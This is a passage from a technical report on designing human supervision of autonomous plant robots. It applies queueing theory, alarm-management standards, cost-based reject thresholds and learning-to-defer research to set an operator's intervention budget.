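The basic formula assumes that the operator attends to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another robot or because the operator has not noticed the problem. To measure both kinds of waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13. Each person used one of four levels of automated support, with three people at each level.

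Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, but 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Waits of the second kind accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell included both kinds of wait, the predicted fan-out fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the support operators had. The 36% fall came from the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Operators using this version were on the loop but still overlooked aircraft that needed help. Operators whose display highlighted their upcoming busy periods fixated on smoothing these out and lost track of the aircraft.

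These percentages are rough because each version had only three participants, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalising from so few. Their aircraft could also get into difficulty without raising an alert, whereas a robot in the uncertain or defer state signals that it needs help. Robots at the plant should therefore wait less time to be noticed when they flag a decision, but not when they are wrong in the act state.

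The corrected formula has another weakness for planning, because waiting time depends on fleet size. Planners cannot use a wait measured with four aircraft to predict the wait with eight. A formula from queueing theory can predict the part of the wait due to queueing.

### The wait at a given workload

The Pollaczek-Khinchine formula gives the average wait for a single server, here the operator, who takes alerts in order of arrival:

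W = λ × E[S²] ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ))

- *W* is the average time an alert waits before the operator starts on it.
- *λ* (lambda) is the arrival rate. At the plant it is 72 alerts an hour, or 0.02 a second. The formula assumes random arrivals, meaning that alerts come independently of one another at a steady average rate.
- *S* is the handling time, and *E[S²]* is the average of its square. The example assumes exponential handling times for each kind of alert, with many short ones, a few long ones and a standard deviation equal to the mean. The average square is then twice the square of the mean: 3,200 for checks, 16,200 for handovers and about 5,367 for the mixture.
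- *ρ* (rho) is utilisation, the arrival rate times the mean handling time. The 60 checks take 2,400 seconds an hour and the 12 handovers 1,080, so ρ is 3,480 ÷ 3,600, or 0.967.

The average wait is therefore 0.02 × 5,367 ÷ (2 × 0.0333) = 1,610 seconds, or about 27 minutes, even though the operator in theory has enough time to answer every alert. About 32 alerts are waiting at any moment, and five of them come from robots that have stopped. Halving the checks to 30 an hour cuts utilisation to 63% and the wait to 110 seconds.

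| Checks an hour | Handovers an hour | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 63% | 1.8 minutes |
| 36 | 12 | 70% | 2.4 minutes |
| 45 | 12 | 80% | 3.9 minutes |
| 54 | 12 | 90% | 8.5 minutes |
| 60 | 12 | 97% | 26.8 minutes |
| 63 | 12 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The wait rises so steeply because the operator can clear a backlog only in the time left over from new alerts. That time is 22 minutes an hour at 63% utilisation, but only two minutes at 97%. If a chance cluster of alerts adds five minutes of work, the operator at 63% catches up in 14 minutes on average. The operator at 97% needs two and a half hours on average, and another cluster will usually arrive before then.

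Variation in handling times lengthens the wait because the formula squares them. If every check took exactly 40 seconds and every handover exactly 90, the wait would be 13 minutes instead of 27. With the relative spread that Cummings and Mitchell measured, it would be about 20. Squaring also gives long tasks more weight, so the 12 handovers contribute slightly more to *E[S²]* than the 60 checks do. Shortening the average handover from 90 to 60 seconds would free six minutes an hour and reduce the wait to 4.8 minutes. Dropping nine checks an hour would free the same six minutes but reduce the wait only to 6.2. Shortening handovers by giving the operator better information can therefore reduce the wait more than cutting the number of checks.

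An average wait can mislead because it includes alerts that are answered immediately. At 63% utilisation, the operator is free for 37% of alerts, and the rest wait nearly three minutes on average. A designer who sets a response window needs to know how many alerts will exceed it, and can estimate this by simulating the queue with the measured handling times. The 27 minutes is a long-run figure. If an eight-hour shift started with an empty queue, the average would still be well below 27 minutes at the end, so a trial lasting an hour or two can make an overloaded post look manageable.

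### How busy is too busy?

Designers often cite 70% as the highest acceptable utilisation. In the example, that would allow 36 checks an hour alongside the 12 handovers, or a fleet of 29 robots at the present rate of alerts. The table shows no sudden change at 70%, so any reason to treat it as a limit has to come from how people behave.

*Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*, by Lee, Kolling and Lewis, traces the figure to work on air traffic controllers and missile operators. In 1978 Schmidt used simulations to time controllers' tasks and put the times into a queueing model. The average delay in the model rose rapidly between 65% and 75% utilisation. Much of that rise is a property of queues, and would also occur with a machine that worked at the same speed and never tired.

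In the missile experiment, Cummings had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight towards urgent targets while also doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. The results suggested that performance fell when utilisation exceeded 70%. That threshold is only approximate because the experiment tested just three fleet sizes, and redirecting missiles under time pressure is quite different from confirming gauge readings.

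Lee and colleagues looked for the effect within short stretches of work and found that the probability of an error rose linearly with utilisation, with no threshold. Twenty-eight students with no experience of air traffic control set the speeds of incoming aircraft to prevent collisions, with breaks of about 8 to 30 seconds between periods of work. The fitted probability of an error was about 28% when students had been busy for a third of the time since the start of the last break, and about 36% when they had been busy for 90% of it. The effect did not build up from one period of work to the next, but no session lasted longer than 20 minutes. Utilisation also rose with the time since the last break, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. The results do suggest that short breaks help, and that an hourly average does not show when errors occur.

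People also take longer to turn to a new problem when they are busier. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) found this in a simulation with 74 participants, and its computer model of the task predicted performance better when it included this effect. *Modeling the impact of workload in network centric supervisory control settings* (Cummings and Nehme, 2010) reports that a similar model without such a correction was too optimistic for teams of four, six and eight vehicles.

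The evidence for leaving operators spare time is much stronger than the evidence for a limit of exactly 70%. A designer can start with 70% as a planning limit, then lower it if the resulting wait is too long for the decisions involved or if operators make too many mistakes. Leaving spare time also fits the simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in which teams of operators seemed to be more effective below their maximum capacity.

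### Alarm rates in the process industries

Chemical plants and refineries have long limited alarms by counting them. Their main reference in Europe is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, usually called EEMUA 191. The current fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm systems* (2024), replaced the 2013 edition. According to PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024), it updates the terminology to match the latest standards and adds material on remote sites. The American standard ISA-18.2 reached its second edition in 2016, and the international standard IEC 62682 reached its second in 2022. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the British safety regulator, still lists older versions, namely the third edition of EEMUA 191 and the 2015 British version of IEC 62682.

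Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, from a supplier of control systems, gives typical limits per operator, many of them taken directly from EEMUA's guide:

| Measure | Target | Action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms an hour | Below 12 | Above 18 |
| Average alarms in ten minutes | 1 to 2 | Above 3 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Below 1% | Above 5% |
| Share of time in alarm flood | Below 1% | Above 5% |

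The two standards use nearly the same figures: about one alarm in ten minutes is very likely acceptable, about two is the most an operator can manage, and more than ten alarms in that time mark the start of an alarm flood. Designers who adopt any of these limits should check them against the current editions.

EEMUA says its guide was written by alarm specialists at high-hazard sites, drawing on experience of process safety. Its limits are therefore best read as practitioners' judgement, not as the result of experiments that raised the alarm rate until operators failed. Many plants have had difficulty meeting them. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that compliance may mean cutting alarms to about a tenth of their current number, and that organisations struggle to do this without making operators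 less aware of the plant.

The robots' 72 alerts an hour are six times the 12 that these limits allow, and the 42 that remain after halving the checks are more than three times the limit. But alarms differ in how much work they take. A process alarm may begin a long diagnosis, and the operator has other duties. Twelve alarms an hour would fill 70% of an operator's time only if each took three and a half minutes, so the limits do not transfer to 40-second checks. The intervention budget for the robots should be set in minutes of operator time. The alarm limits are still useful as a warning that the handling times may be underestimated.

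The flood limit does transfer, because it draws attention to bursts. If alarms arrived at random at the target rate of 12 an hour, fewer than one ten-minute period in 100,000 would contain more than ten alarms. But the guidance allows for nearly one such period in a hundred, because real alarms often share a cause and arrive together.

### What the calculation leaves out

The queueing formula ignores causes that trigger many alerts at once. For example, low sun on a row of dials leads many robots to request checks within minutes. If a power fault stops ten robots at once, the handovers add up to 15 minutes of work, and the last robot waits more than 13 minutes even if the operator was idle beforehand. The operator's average utilisation over the day barely changes. A designer should therefore also run the calculation on recorded or simulated alert times, including the worst hour.

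Fatigue, frequent switching between robots and the pressure of a visible queue can also increase handling times. At 97% utilisation, a 4% slowdown pushes the workload above 100%, and the queue keeps growing. At 63%, the same slowdown raises utilisation to 66% and lengthens the average wait by only about 18 seconds. Spare capacity also protects against errors in the original timings.

Some omissions make the formula overestimate waiting times. It assumes that every alert stays in the queue until the operator answers it, but at the plant an unanswered check expires and the default on timeout takes effect. A stopped robot also raises no new alerts. Both effects shorten the queue while decisions go unchecked and robots sit idle, so a short queue does not prove that the operator is keeping up. Serving handovers first would shorten the wait for stopped robots and lengthen it for checks.

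Very low workloads cause a different problem. By 1983, the National Academies had observed that automation was creating jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom and complacency can reduce awareness, as overload can, and that a problem may then go unnoticed for seconds to minutes. Low workload affects performance less consistently. In a long simulated mission with little to do, run in Cummings's laboratory at MIT, people paid less attention as the hours passed, but some performed better than participants in a busier study and others performed worse. The best performers stayed intensely focused or switched between tasks to keep themselves engaged.

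A fleet that raised only two handovers an hour would fill 5% of the operator's time, and the formula would predict an average wait of about five seconds from the alert's arrival. The formula assumes that a free operator starts work at once. An operator who has had no alerts for half an hour may take far longer, so the designer needs to measure how long operators take to notice an alert in quiet hours as well as busy ones.

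## Setting the two thresholds against an intervention budget

At a planning limit of 70%, the plant's operator has an intervention budget of 42 minutes an hour for alerts. The two thresholds determine which decisions use that time. A designer can derive the thresholds from the costs of errors, checks and handovers, then adjust them until the alerts fit the budget.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, considered a machine that can only answer or decline, and chose between the two by comparing expected costs. Let *c* be the chance that the machine's best answer is right, *L* the loss from a wrong answer and *r* the cost of declining. Answering costs (1 − *c*)*L* on average, so the machine should answer when

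*c* > 1 − *r* ÷ *L*

If declining is a fifth as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need the exact probability. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96, for example, lead to the same decision. The score has to be accurate near the threshold but can be rougher elsewhere.

The 1957 paper also gives a second version of the problem that minimises the error rate for a given rejection rate. That rejection rate is already a budget, but it counts cases and ignores how long each takes. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a later variant by Pietraszek that minimises cost while keeping the rejection rate under a cap.

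In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow showed that the error rate can be calculated directly from the curve of rejections against the threshold. As *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains, this means that extra rejections bring diminishing returns. A case exactly at a threshold of 0.90 has a 10% chance of being wrong, so rejecting ten such cases prevents one error on average. At a threshold of 0.99, it takes a hundred rejections to prevent one error.

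### Deriving two thresholds from three costs

The ladder has three options, so the designer needs to know the cost of each. The example uses these invented values, in arbitrary units of loss:

- *c* is the chance that the proposed action is right.
- *L* = 1,000 is the loss from a wrong action.
- *r1* = 10 is the cost of a check.
- *q* = 0.8 is the chance that a check catches an error.
- *r2* = 40 is the cost of a handover, including the delay to the stopped robot.
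- *e* = 0.02 is the operator's own error rate when deciding a handover.

| State | Expected cost | At *c* = 0.99 | At *c* = 0.90 | At *c* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | (1 − *c*)*L* | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| Uncertain | *r1* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)*L* | 12 | 30 | 110 |
| Defer | *r2* + *eL* | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Acting is cheapest at 0.99, a check at 0.90 and a handover at 0.50. Each threshold lies where two neighbouring costs are equal.

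For the upper threshold, setting the costs of act and uncertain equal gives (1 − *c*)*qL* = *r1*. At that point, the errors that checks would catch are worth exactly what the checks cost. Therefore

upper threshold = 1 − *r1* ÷ (*qL*) = 1 − 10 ÷ 800 = 0.9875

Setting the costs of uncertain and defer equal gives

lower threshold = 1 − (*r2* + *eL* − *r1*) ÷ ((1 − *q*)*L*) = 1 − 50 ÷ 200 = 0.75

Medicine has used the same reasoning for decades. A doctor who can only treat or not treat needs one threshold, the probability of disease above which treatment is worthwhile. According to *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, Pauker and Kassirer replaced it with two thresholds for when a doctor can first order an imperfect test. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* describes the test as splitting the original threshold, and adds that a test is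 worth its cost only if the result could change the decision.

A check splits the robot's threshold in the same way. Without checks, a robot would choose only between acting and handing over, and the threshold between them would be 1 − *e* − *r2* ÷ *L*, or 0.94. Lonkar (2026) derives this rule for invoices and bank statements in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. Adding checks replaces that threshold with two, at 0.9875 and 0.75. Checks are worth offering only if *r1* is less than *q*(*r2* + *eL*), so in the example they must catch more than one error in six. At one in six, the two thresholds meet at 0.94, and below that the designer should drop the uncertain state.

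If hurried operators catch only half the errors, *q* falls to 0.5, the upper threshold becomes 0.98 and the lower one becomes 0.90. The uncertain band shrinks to about a third of its former width, and decisions with a confidence between 0.75 and 0.90 become handovers, which take more than twice as long as checks. Correcting the thresholds for hurried checking can therefore give the operator more work. This result assumes that hurry affects only checks. If the error rate on handovers also rises to 0.10, the lower threshold is 0.74, close to its original value of 0.75. Designers need to measure both *q* and *e* at the workload the operator will actually have.

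The formulas also assume that the operator answers every check. Suppose a quarter go unanswered and the system goes ahead when a check times out. The upper threshold stays at 0.9875, because an unanswered check takes none of the operator's time and prevents no errors. The lower threshold rises to about 0.87, because checks now give less protection against doubtful actions.

One pair of thresholds rarely suits every kind of decision. With the other values unchanged, the thresholds for a gauge reading with *L* = 200 are 0.9375 and 0.15, so the robot almost never hands it over. For closing a valve, with *L* = 10,000, they are 0.99875 and 0.885. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* gives another reason for separate thresholds. Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and a separate threshold for each class did better on remote-sensing images. Since the formulas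 treat *c* as a true probability, the designer has to calibrate the score before applying them.

### Putting a price on operator time

The costs *r1* and *r2* cover only the alert itself, not the delay it causes to other alerts while the operator deals with it. The designer can account for this delay by adding a fixed amount for each second of operator time. At 0.5 a second, a 40-second check adds 20 to *r1*, raising it to 30, and a 90-second handover adds 45 to *r2*, raising it to 85. With *q* at 0.8, the thresholds fall to 0.9625 and 0.625.

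To set the weight on operator time, the designer takes a recorded sample of scores, computes the thresholds for a trial weight and adds up the operator time they would require. The designer then raises the weight if the total exceeds the budget, or lowers it if there is time to spare. If the budget is large enough for every worthwhile alert, the weight is zero. The table shows this calculation for an invented distribution of scores at the plant.

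| Price per second | Upper threshold | Lower threshold | Checks an hour | Handovers an hour | Operator time | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9875 | 0.75 | 208 | 32 | 187 minutes | 311% |
| 0.5 | 0.9625 | 0.625 | 60 | 12 | 58 minutes | 97% |
| 1.1 | 0.9325 | 0.475 | 54 | 4 | 42 minutes | 70% |

With no penalty on operator time, the thresholds would create enough work to occupy more than three operators without a pause. The plant's present alert rate corresponds to a penalty of 0.5, and meeting the 70% limit requires a penalty of 1.1. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1.1 turns 14 checks into act decisions and 8 handovers into checks. If the scores are calibrated, this adds about 1.1 expected errors an hour and frees 16 minutes of operator time.

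The loss saved by each extra second of operator time can also guide staffing. At 1.1 units a second, one more minute would save about 66 units of loss, which a manager can compare with the cost of providing that minute. This rate holds only for small changes, because each added minute goes to a less valuable alert than the one before.

Lonkar puts both a weight and a cap on review effort. The cap can be a share of cases or a number of reviewer-hours, the unit of the plant's budget. The paper is theoretical and does not test the method on data. A designer can also let the weight change with the current queue instead of fixing it for the shift.

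### When a safety rule fixes the lower threshold

Raising the weight on operator time from 0 to 1.1 lowers the upper threshold by 0.055 and the lower threshold by 0.275. At a weight of 1.1, a robot may submit a proposal that is more likely wrong than right, and it carries the proposal out if nobody answers and the default is to go ahead. This can happen because the formula trades losses from errors against seconds of operator time.

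A plant's owner may reject that exchange where an error could injure someone. For such cases, Lonkar sets limits on the rates of critical errors, which apply whatever the average cost. If no threshold meets all the limits, the system does not qualify to work by itself, and nobody may relax the threshold after seeing errors in the test. For the ladder, a simple safety rule fixes the lower threshold, so that a handover never becomes a check just because operators are busy. Only the upper threshold can then move to meet the budget.

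Suppose the rule fixes the lower threshold at 0.625. The 12 handovers take 18 minutes, which leaves 24 minutes, enough for 36 checks. In the invented distribution, the upper threshold has to fall to about 0.88 to bring the checks down to 36. More decisions proceed unchecked than in the 1.1 row of the table, but the robots still hand over every decision with confidence below 0.625.

If the rule fixes the lower threshold at 0.75, the 32 handovers take 48 minutes, and the budget runs out before the first check. Changing the upper threshold cannot fix this, so the plant would need a smaller fleet, another operator, faster handovers or robots that get stuck less often. The budget can also run out if a limit on errors among act decisions prevents the designer from lowering the upper threshold. The designer should therefore add up the time for mandatory alerts before adjusting anything else.

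### Finding thresholds for a fixed number of reviews

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) uses a review budget instead of a set of costs to choose the two thresholds. As in the payment filter, cases between the thresholds go to human review and the rest are handled automatically. The method searches for the pair of thresholds that performs best while sending no more than the budgeted number of cases to review. Repeating the search for different budgets traces a curve, the Pareto frontier, which shows the best performance available at each level of review.

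The best cases to review depend on the measure of performance. When the measure is accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, the machine answers yes if *p*, the probability that the right answer is yes, is above 0.5, and no if it is below. Its chance of error is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, and a perfect review removes that error. A review therefore prevents half an error on average when *p* is 0.5, the maximum, and a tenth of an error when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9. A fixed budget should go to the cases closest to 0.5, whatever the distribution of scores.

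F1 is a different measure, which gives no credit for correctly answering no:

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

For a calibrated classifier, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half the F1 it achieves, so it is never above 0.5. If the best F1 is 0.8, the cut-off is 0.4, and review is most useful for cases whose predicted probability of being positive, *p*, is close to 0.4. The useful range is uneven around the cut-off because, at that F1, correcting a missed positive raises the score 1.5 times as much as removing a false alarm. Reviews bring at least half the maximum benefit when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.7, compared with 0.25 to 0.75 for accuracy. For the robots, F1 might suit a search for rare leaks, while accuracy or expected cost would suit gauge readings.

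As written, the main objective in Muric and Minton's paper is a poor basis for setting the thresholds. They describe it as the expected number of correct decisions, but their formula counts only true positives, and counts them equally whether the machine or a reviewer accepts them. The upper threshold therefore cancels out, and a system could reach the maximum by accepting every case without review. They observe that the measure barely changes with the upper threshold and attribute this to the distribution of scores, but it follows from the formula. They also mention a version that counts all correct decisions and one that weights errors by cost, and either would avoid the problem.

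Muric and Minton simulated batches of 10,000 cases to see how the trade-off depends on the scores. They drew the probability scores from a mixture of two distributions, one concentrated near 0 and the other near 1, in three different proportions. For each mixture, they paired 30 lower thresholds between 0.01 and 0.50 with 30 upper thresholds between 0.50 and 0.99, and ran each of the 900 pairs 100 times. With the balanced mixture, the best F1 from reviewing 20% of cases was about 0.93. Reviewing more cases raised F1 by smaller and smaller amounts. Precision, the share of accepted cases that are truly positive, levelled off after a small amount of review, while recall, the share of positives found, rose more gradually.

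They also applied the method to scores from their own system for matching records that refer to the same person or thing. The estimated F1 was above 0.985 with less than 3% of cases under review. But they had no correct answers for these records, so they computed F1 by assuming that the scores were calibrated. This estimate shows that the procedure runs on real scores, but provides no independent evidence that the matches were right. The difference from the simulation shows how much the required review depends on the distribution of scores, so a designer should use recorded scores from the actual system.

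The framework assumes that reviewers are always right. Muric and Minton chose this to isolate the effect of the thresholds, and consider the extension to imperfect reviewers straightforward. With two automatic bands and one review band, the assumption mostly overstates the benefit of review. If reviewers were wrong 2% of the time, reviewing cases above 98% confidence would add errors, so the returns would eventually become negative instead of just shrinking. In the ladder, the robots would never defer, because if *q* is 1, a check costs 10 however doubtful the proposal, which is always less than a handover.

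### Sharing cases among several people

A confidence threshold uses only the machine's chance of being right. Learning-to-defer methods also estimate the person's chance and assign each case to whoever is more likely to get it right. With several people, this creates a capacity problem because the best of them would receive every difficult case.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, address this with a method called DeCCaF, which has three parts:

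1. A classifier estimates the probability that the case is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates the probability that each analyst would judge the case correctly. It needs only one analyst's past answer per case, while earlier methods typically needed every analyst's answer to every case.
3. A solver assigns a whole batch of cases at once, maximising the expected number of correct decisions while respecting each analyst's capacity for that batch. To account for unequal costs, both models give more weight in training to the cases where an error costs more.

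Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public set of a million synthetic bank-account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model first selected suspicious applications, at one of two false-positive rates. Nine simulated analysts and the classifier then each judged about a tenth of the alerts. They also varied how heavily wrongly rejecting an honest customer counted relative to missing a fraud, which gave six scenarios, and ran 25 variations of each. They compared DeCCaF with random assignment and with one-versus-all, an earlier method that trains a separate model for each analyst and passes a case to the next-best analyst when the best has no capacity left.

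| False-positive rate of alerts | Cost of a false alarm (missed fraud = 1) | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-versus-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

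The last four columns give the average cost of errors per 100 cases. Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.4%, and the reductions relative to one-versus-all in the table range from 6% to 15%. DeCCaF was significantly better than one-versus-all in five scenarios. In the first scenario, it did no better than random assignment because its model of the analysts was worse than chance at ranking their correct and incorrect judgements, and so was no help in choosing between analysts.

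In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) show why a price on time works in general. If each person or machine may handle only a fixed share of the tasks, the best policy subtracts a constant from each one's expected accuracy and gives the task to the one with the highest result. Each constant is a shadow price, the value of a little more capacity for that person or machine. The plant's price per second works the same way but applies to time instead of tasks.

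Their method learns how accurate each person or classifier is as tasks arrive, and raises the penalty on any that has received more than its share. In one experiment, they trained two classifiers on medical images from two hospitals and tested them on images from a third. With the work split equally, the combined error rate was about 23%, lower than either classifier achieved alone. A benchmark with no capacity limits that had already learned from all the test cases reached about 16%. In another experiment, a human annotator shared noisy photographs with a neural network, and learned assignment again made fewer errors than random assignment.

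Assigning tasks in batches of 100 gave slightly better results than assigning them one at a time. At the plant, the fleet takes five minutes to make 100 decisions, so batching would delay decisions that need no human attention. A designer could batch only the checks, which can wait, and send handovers to the operator straight away.

The budget in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) limits the number of expert opinions used to train the system, not the experts' workload once it is running. For each training example, the method asks at most one expert, and only when the answer is likely to be informative. On ten public datasets, it matched the accuracy of the standard method with roughly 35–40% as many opinions on two-class problems and less than 30% on problems with more classes. The experts were simulated, each always right about one class and guessing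 at random on the others, which makes their strengths unusually easy to learn.

### When learned assignment beats a threshold

For one machine and one operator with limited capacity, Wu and colleagues prove that the best policy ranks cases by how much more accurate the operator is than the machine, and gives the operator those at the top. If the operator is equally accurate on every case, this ranking runs from the machine's lowest confidence to its highest, so a plain confidence threshold is optimal. A learned method can do better only if the operator's accuracy varies enough between cases to change the order.

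Suppose the operator has time for 50 of 100 doubtful decisions. Half are gauges obscured by glare, which the robot reads correctly 70% of the time and the operator, looking at the same photograph, 75%. The other half are blocked walkways, where the robot chooses correctly 80% of the time and the operator 98%. A confidence threshold sends the gauges to the operator and prevents 2.5 errors on average. Ranking by the difference in accuracy sends the walkways instead and prevents 9. But separate thresholds for gauges and walkways, each with its own *q* and *e*, would do the same without a learned model of the operator. The model becomes useful when accuracy varies within each kind of decision, or when several operators have different strengths.

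The experiments don't show how large the gain is in practice. Alves and colleagues did not test a simple rule that defers the classifier's least confident cases, and they had the classifier decide only a tenth of the alerts. Wu and colleagues mainly compared their method with random assignment, which a confidence threshold could also beat. Muric and Minton suggest plotting learned methods against the frontier for simple thresholds, but did not do so. A designer can make this comparison on recorded cases by giving both methods the same number of operator minutes and comparing the losses from the remaining errors.

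Learned assignment also needs data on each person. Alves and colleagues trained on about 2,900 judgements per analyst, and both DeCCaF and one-versus-all got worse with fewer. At 72 alerts an hour, the plant's operator would take 40 hours to produce that many, and someone would still have to determine which answers were right. Operator absences are also a problem for methods that train the classifier and the deferral rule together. A classifier trained this way can fail to learn the cases that the rule defers, so it performs worst on them when no operator is available. Alves and colleagues trained the two separately for this reason.

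## Changing the alert rate as the workload changes

With a penalty of 1.1 on each second of operator time, the plant's thresholds produce an average of 42 minutes of alerts an hour. Even if alerts arrive at random and conditions never change, nearly half of all hours bring more than 42 minutes of work, and about one in fifty brings more than 60. The spread is wider when many alerts have the same cause, such as low sun on the dials. Suppose an eight-hour shift has six quiet hours with 30 minutes of alerts each and two hours of low sun with 78 minutes each. The average is still 42, but the operator is 36 minutes behind when the sun moves off the dials and needs another 72 minutes to catch up.

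A designer can respond by giving the system an alert allowance that refills over time, or by tying the thresholds to the queue or to the operator's fatigue.

### An allowance that refills

RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid, has organised contests for software agents that control a simulated grid. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2021 edition, which limited the agents' alarms. Each agent ran the grid in five-minute steps through 24 one-week scenarios. It could switch lines, reconfigure substations or change how much the power plants produced. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. A scenario ended in failure as soon as the grid could no longer meet all demand.

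An agent with little confidence in its own actions could send the operator an alarm that named one of three regions as the source of the trouble. Each alarm used 1 unit of an "attention budget", which refilled at 1.5 units a day and was capped at 3. An agent with less than 1 unit could not send an alarm. Three alarms in a row, which took 15 minutes, emptied a full budget. The agent then had to wait about 16 hours before it could send another, twice as long as the longest line outage the opponent could cause.

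An alarm counted only if the agent sent it 10 to 60 minutes before a failure, and 35 minutes was ideal. The agent earned up to 100 points for a failure with a valid alarm, or a third less if the alarm named the wrong region, and lost 200 points for a failure without one. It earned the full 100 for a week without failure, however many alarms it had sent, so the only penalty for a needless alarm was the unit it used up. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

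| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms a day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average budget | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Time with less than 1 unit | 1.5% | 10% |

Both agents sent alarms at about half the rate at which the budget refilled, so neither was short of budget on average. The runner-up still spent a tenth of its time unable to send an alarm, because its alarms came in bursts. It reacted quickly to any overload, whereas the winner searched up to four steps ahead for actions that would clear the overload and sent an alarm only if it found none. In one January scenario, the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the grid failed, which was too early to count. The winner survived that period with four actions and failed four days later, with enough budget left for a valid alarm 20 minutes before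 the failure.

The agents were worse at identifying where the trouble was. Their individual scores fit the published formula only if the penalty for bad timing is squared. If it is, eight of the nine valid warnings named the wrong region.

Marot and colleagues also tried simple alarm rules in 24 one-month scenarios. The first rule sent an alarm when a line was out of service and the grid was overloaded. It gave a valid warning in 14 scenarios when combined with an agent that took no action, but in only 10 with an agent that corrected faults. A second rule also simulated the loss of further lines, which raised the figures to 21 and 13. Failure is easy to predict for an idle agent, because an overload that nobody corrects soon brings the grid down. An agent that corrects faults clears many of the overloads that trigger the rule, so those alarms use up the alarm budget needlessly, and its remaining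 failures have less obvious causes. An alarm rule therefore has to predict what will happen after the system has tried its own remedies. For example, a robot that raised an alert at every obstruction would waste the operator's time if it usually found a way round.

The contest's attention budget was a formula, and no human operators took part to answer the alarms, so the results cannot show that 1.5 alarms a day suits a person or that a warning would have saved the grid. Later editions did not test these questions either. The 2022 edition, whose design is described in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), turned to grids with a large share of renewable power. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes the 2023 edition as a repeat, and its account of the two contests mentions no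 attention budget.

Grid operators have begun to use a related tool, GridOptions, in a control room. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) report in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that it offers engineers several plans for relieving congestion over the next 24 hours and leaves every action to them. They list a measure of uncertainty among the features it still needs, so its use so far does not show whether rationing confidence-based alerts works.

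At the plant, the allowance should be measured in minutes of operator time. Suppose it refills at 42 minutes an hour, holds at most 10 minutes, and drops by an alert's average handling time whenever one is sent. The alerts in any hour then take about 52 minutes at most, plus any handovers that arrive after the allowance has run out. Those handovers still have to reach the operator because the robots have already stopped. When the allowance is too low for a check, the robot applies the stated default without asking.

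An allowance is easy to build and explain, but it limits the number of alerts sent without accounting for the operator's progress through them. It can hold back an alert from someone who has cleared the queue early and send one to someone stuck on a difficult handover. Alerts that come early are also more likely to be sent than later ones.

### Thresholds that follow the queue

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive a rule that responds directly to the queue. In their model, a language model answers questions one at a time and attaches one of *K* confidence levels to each answer. The system either accepts the answer or sends the question to a queue for human experts, who clear a random number of questions each round. Each accepted wrong answer costs *L*, each review costs *r*, and each question in the queue adds a holding cost every round.

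Let *h* be the share of answers at a given confidence level that are right, and let *M*(*b*) be the full cost of one more deferral when *b* questions are already in the queue. *M*(*b*) includes *r* and all the extra waiting that the deferral causes, now and later. The system should defer when

*h* < 1 − *M*(*b*) ÷ *L*

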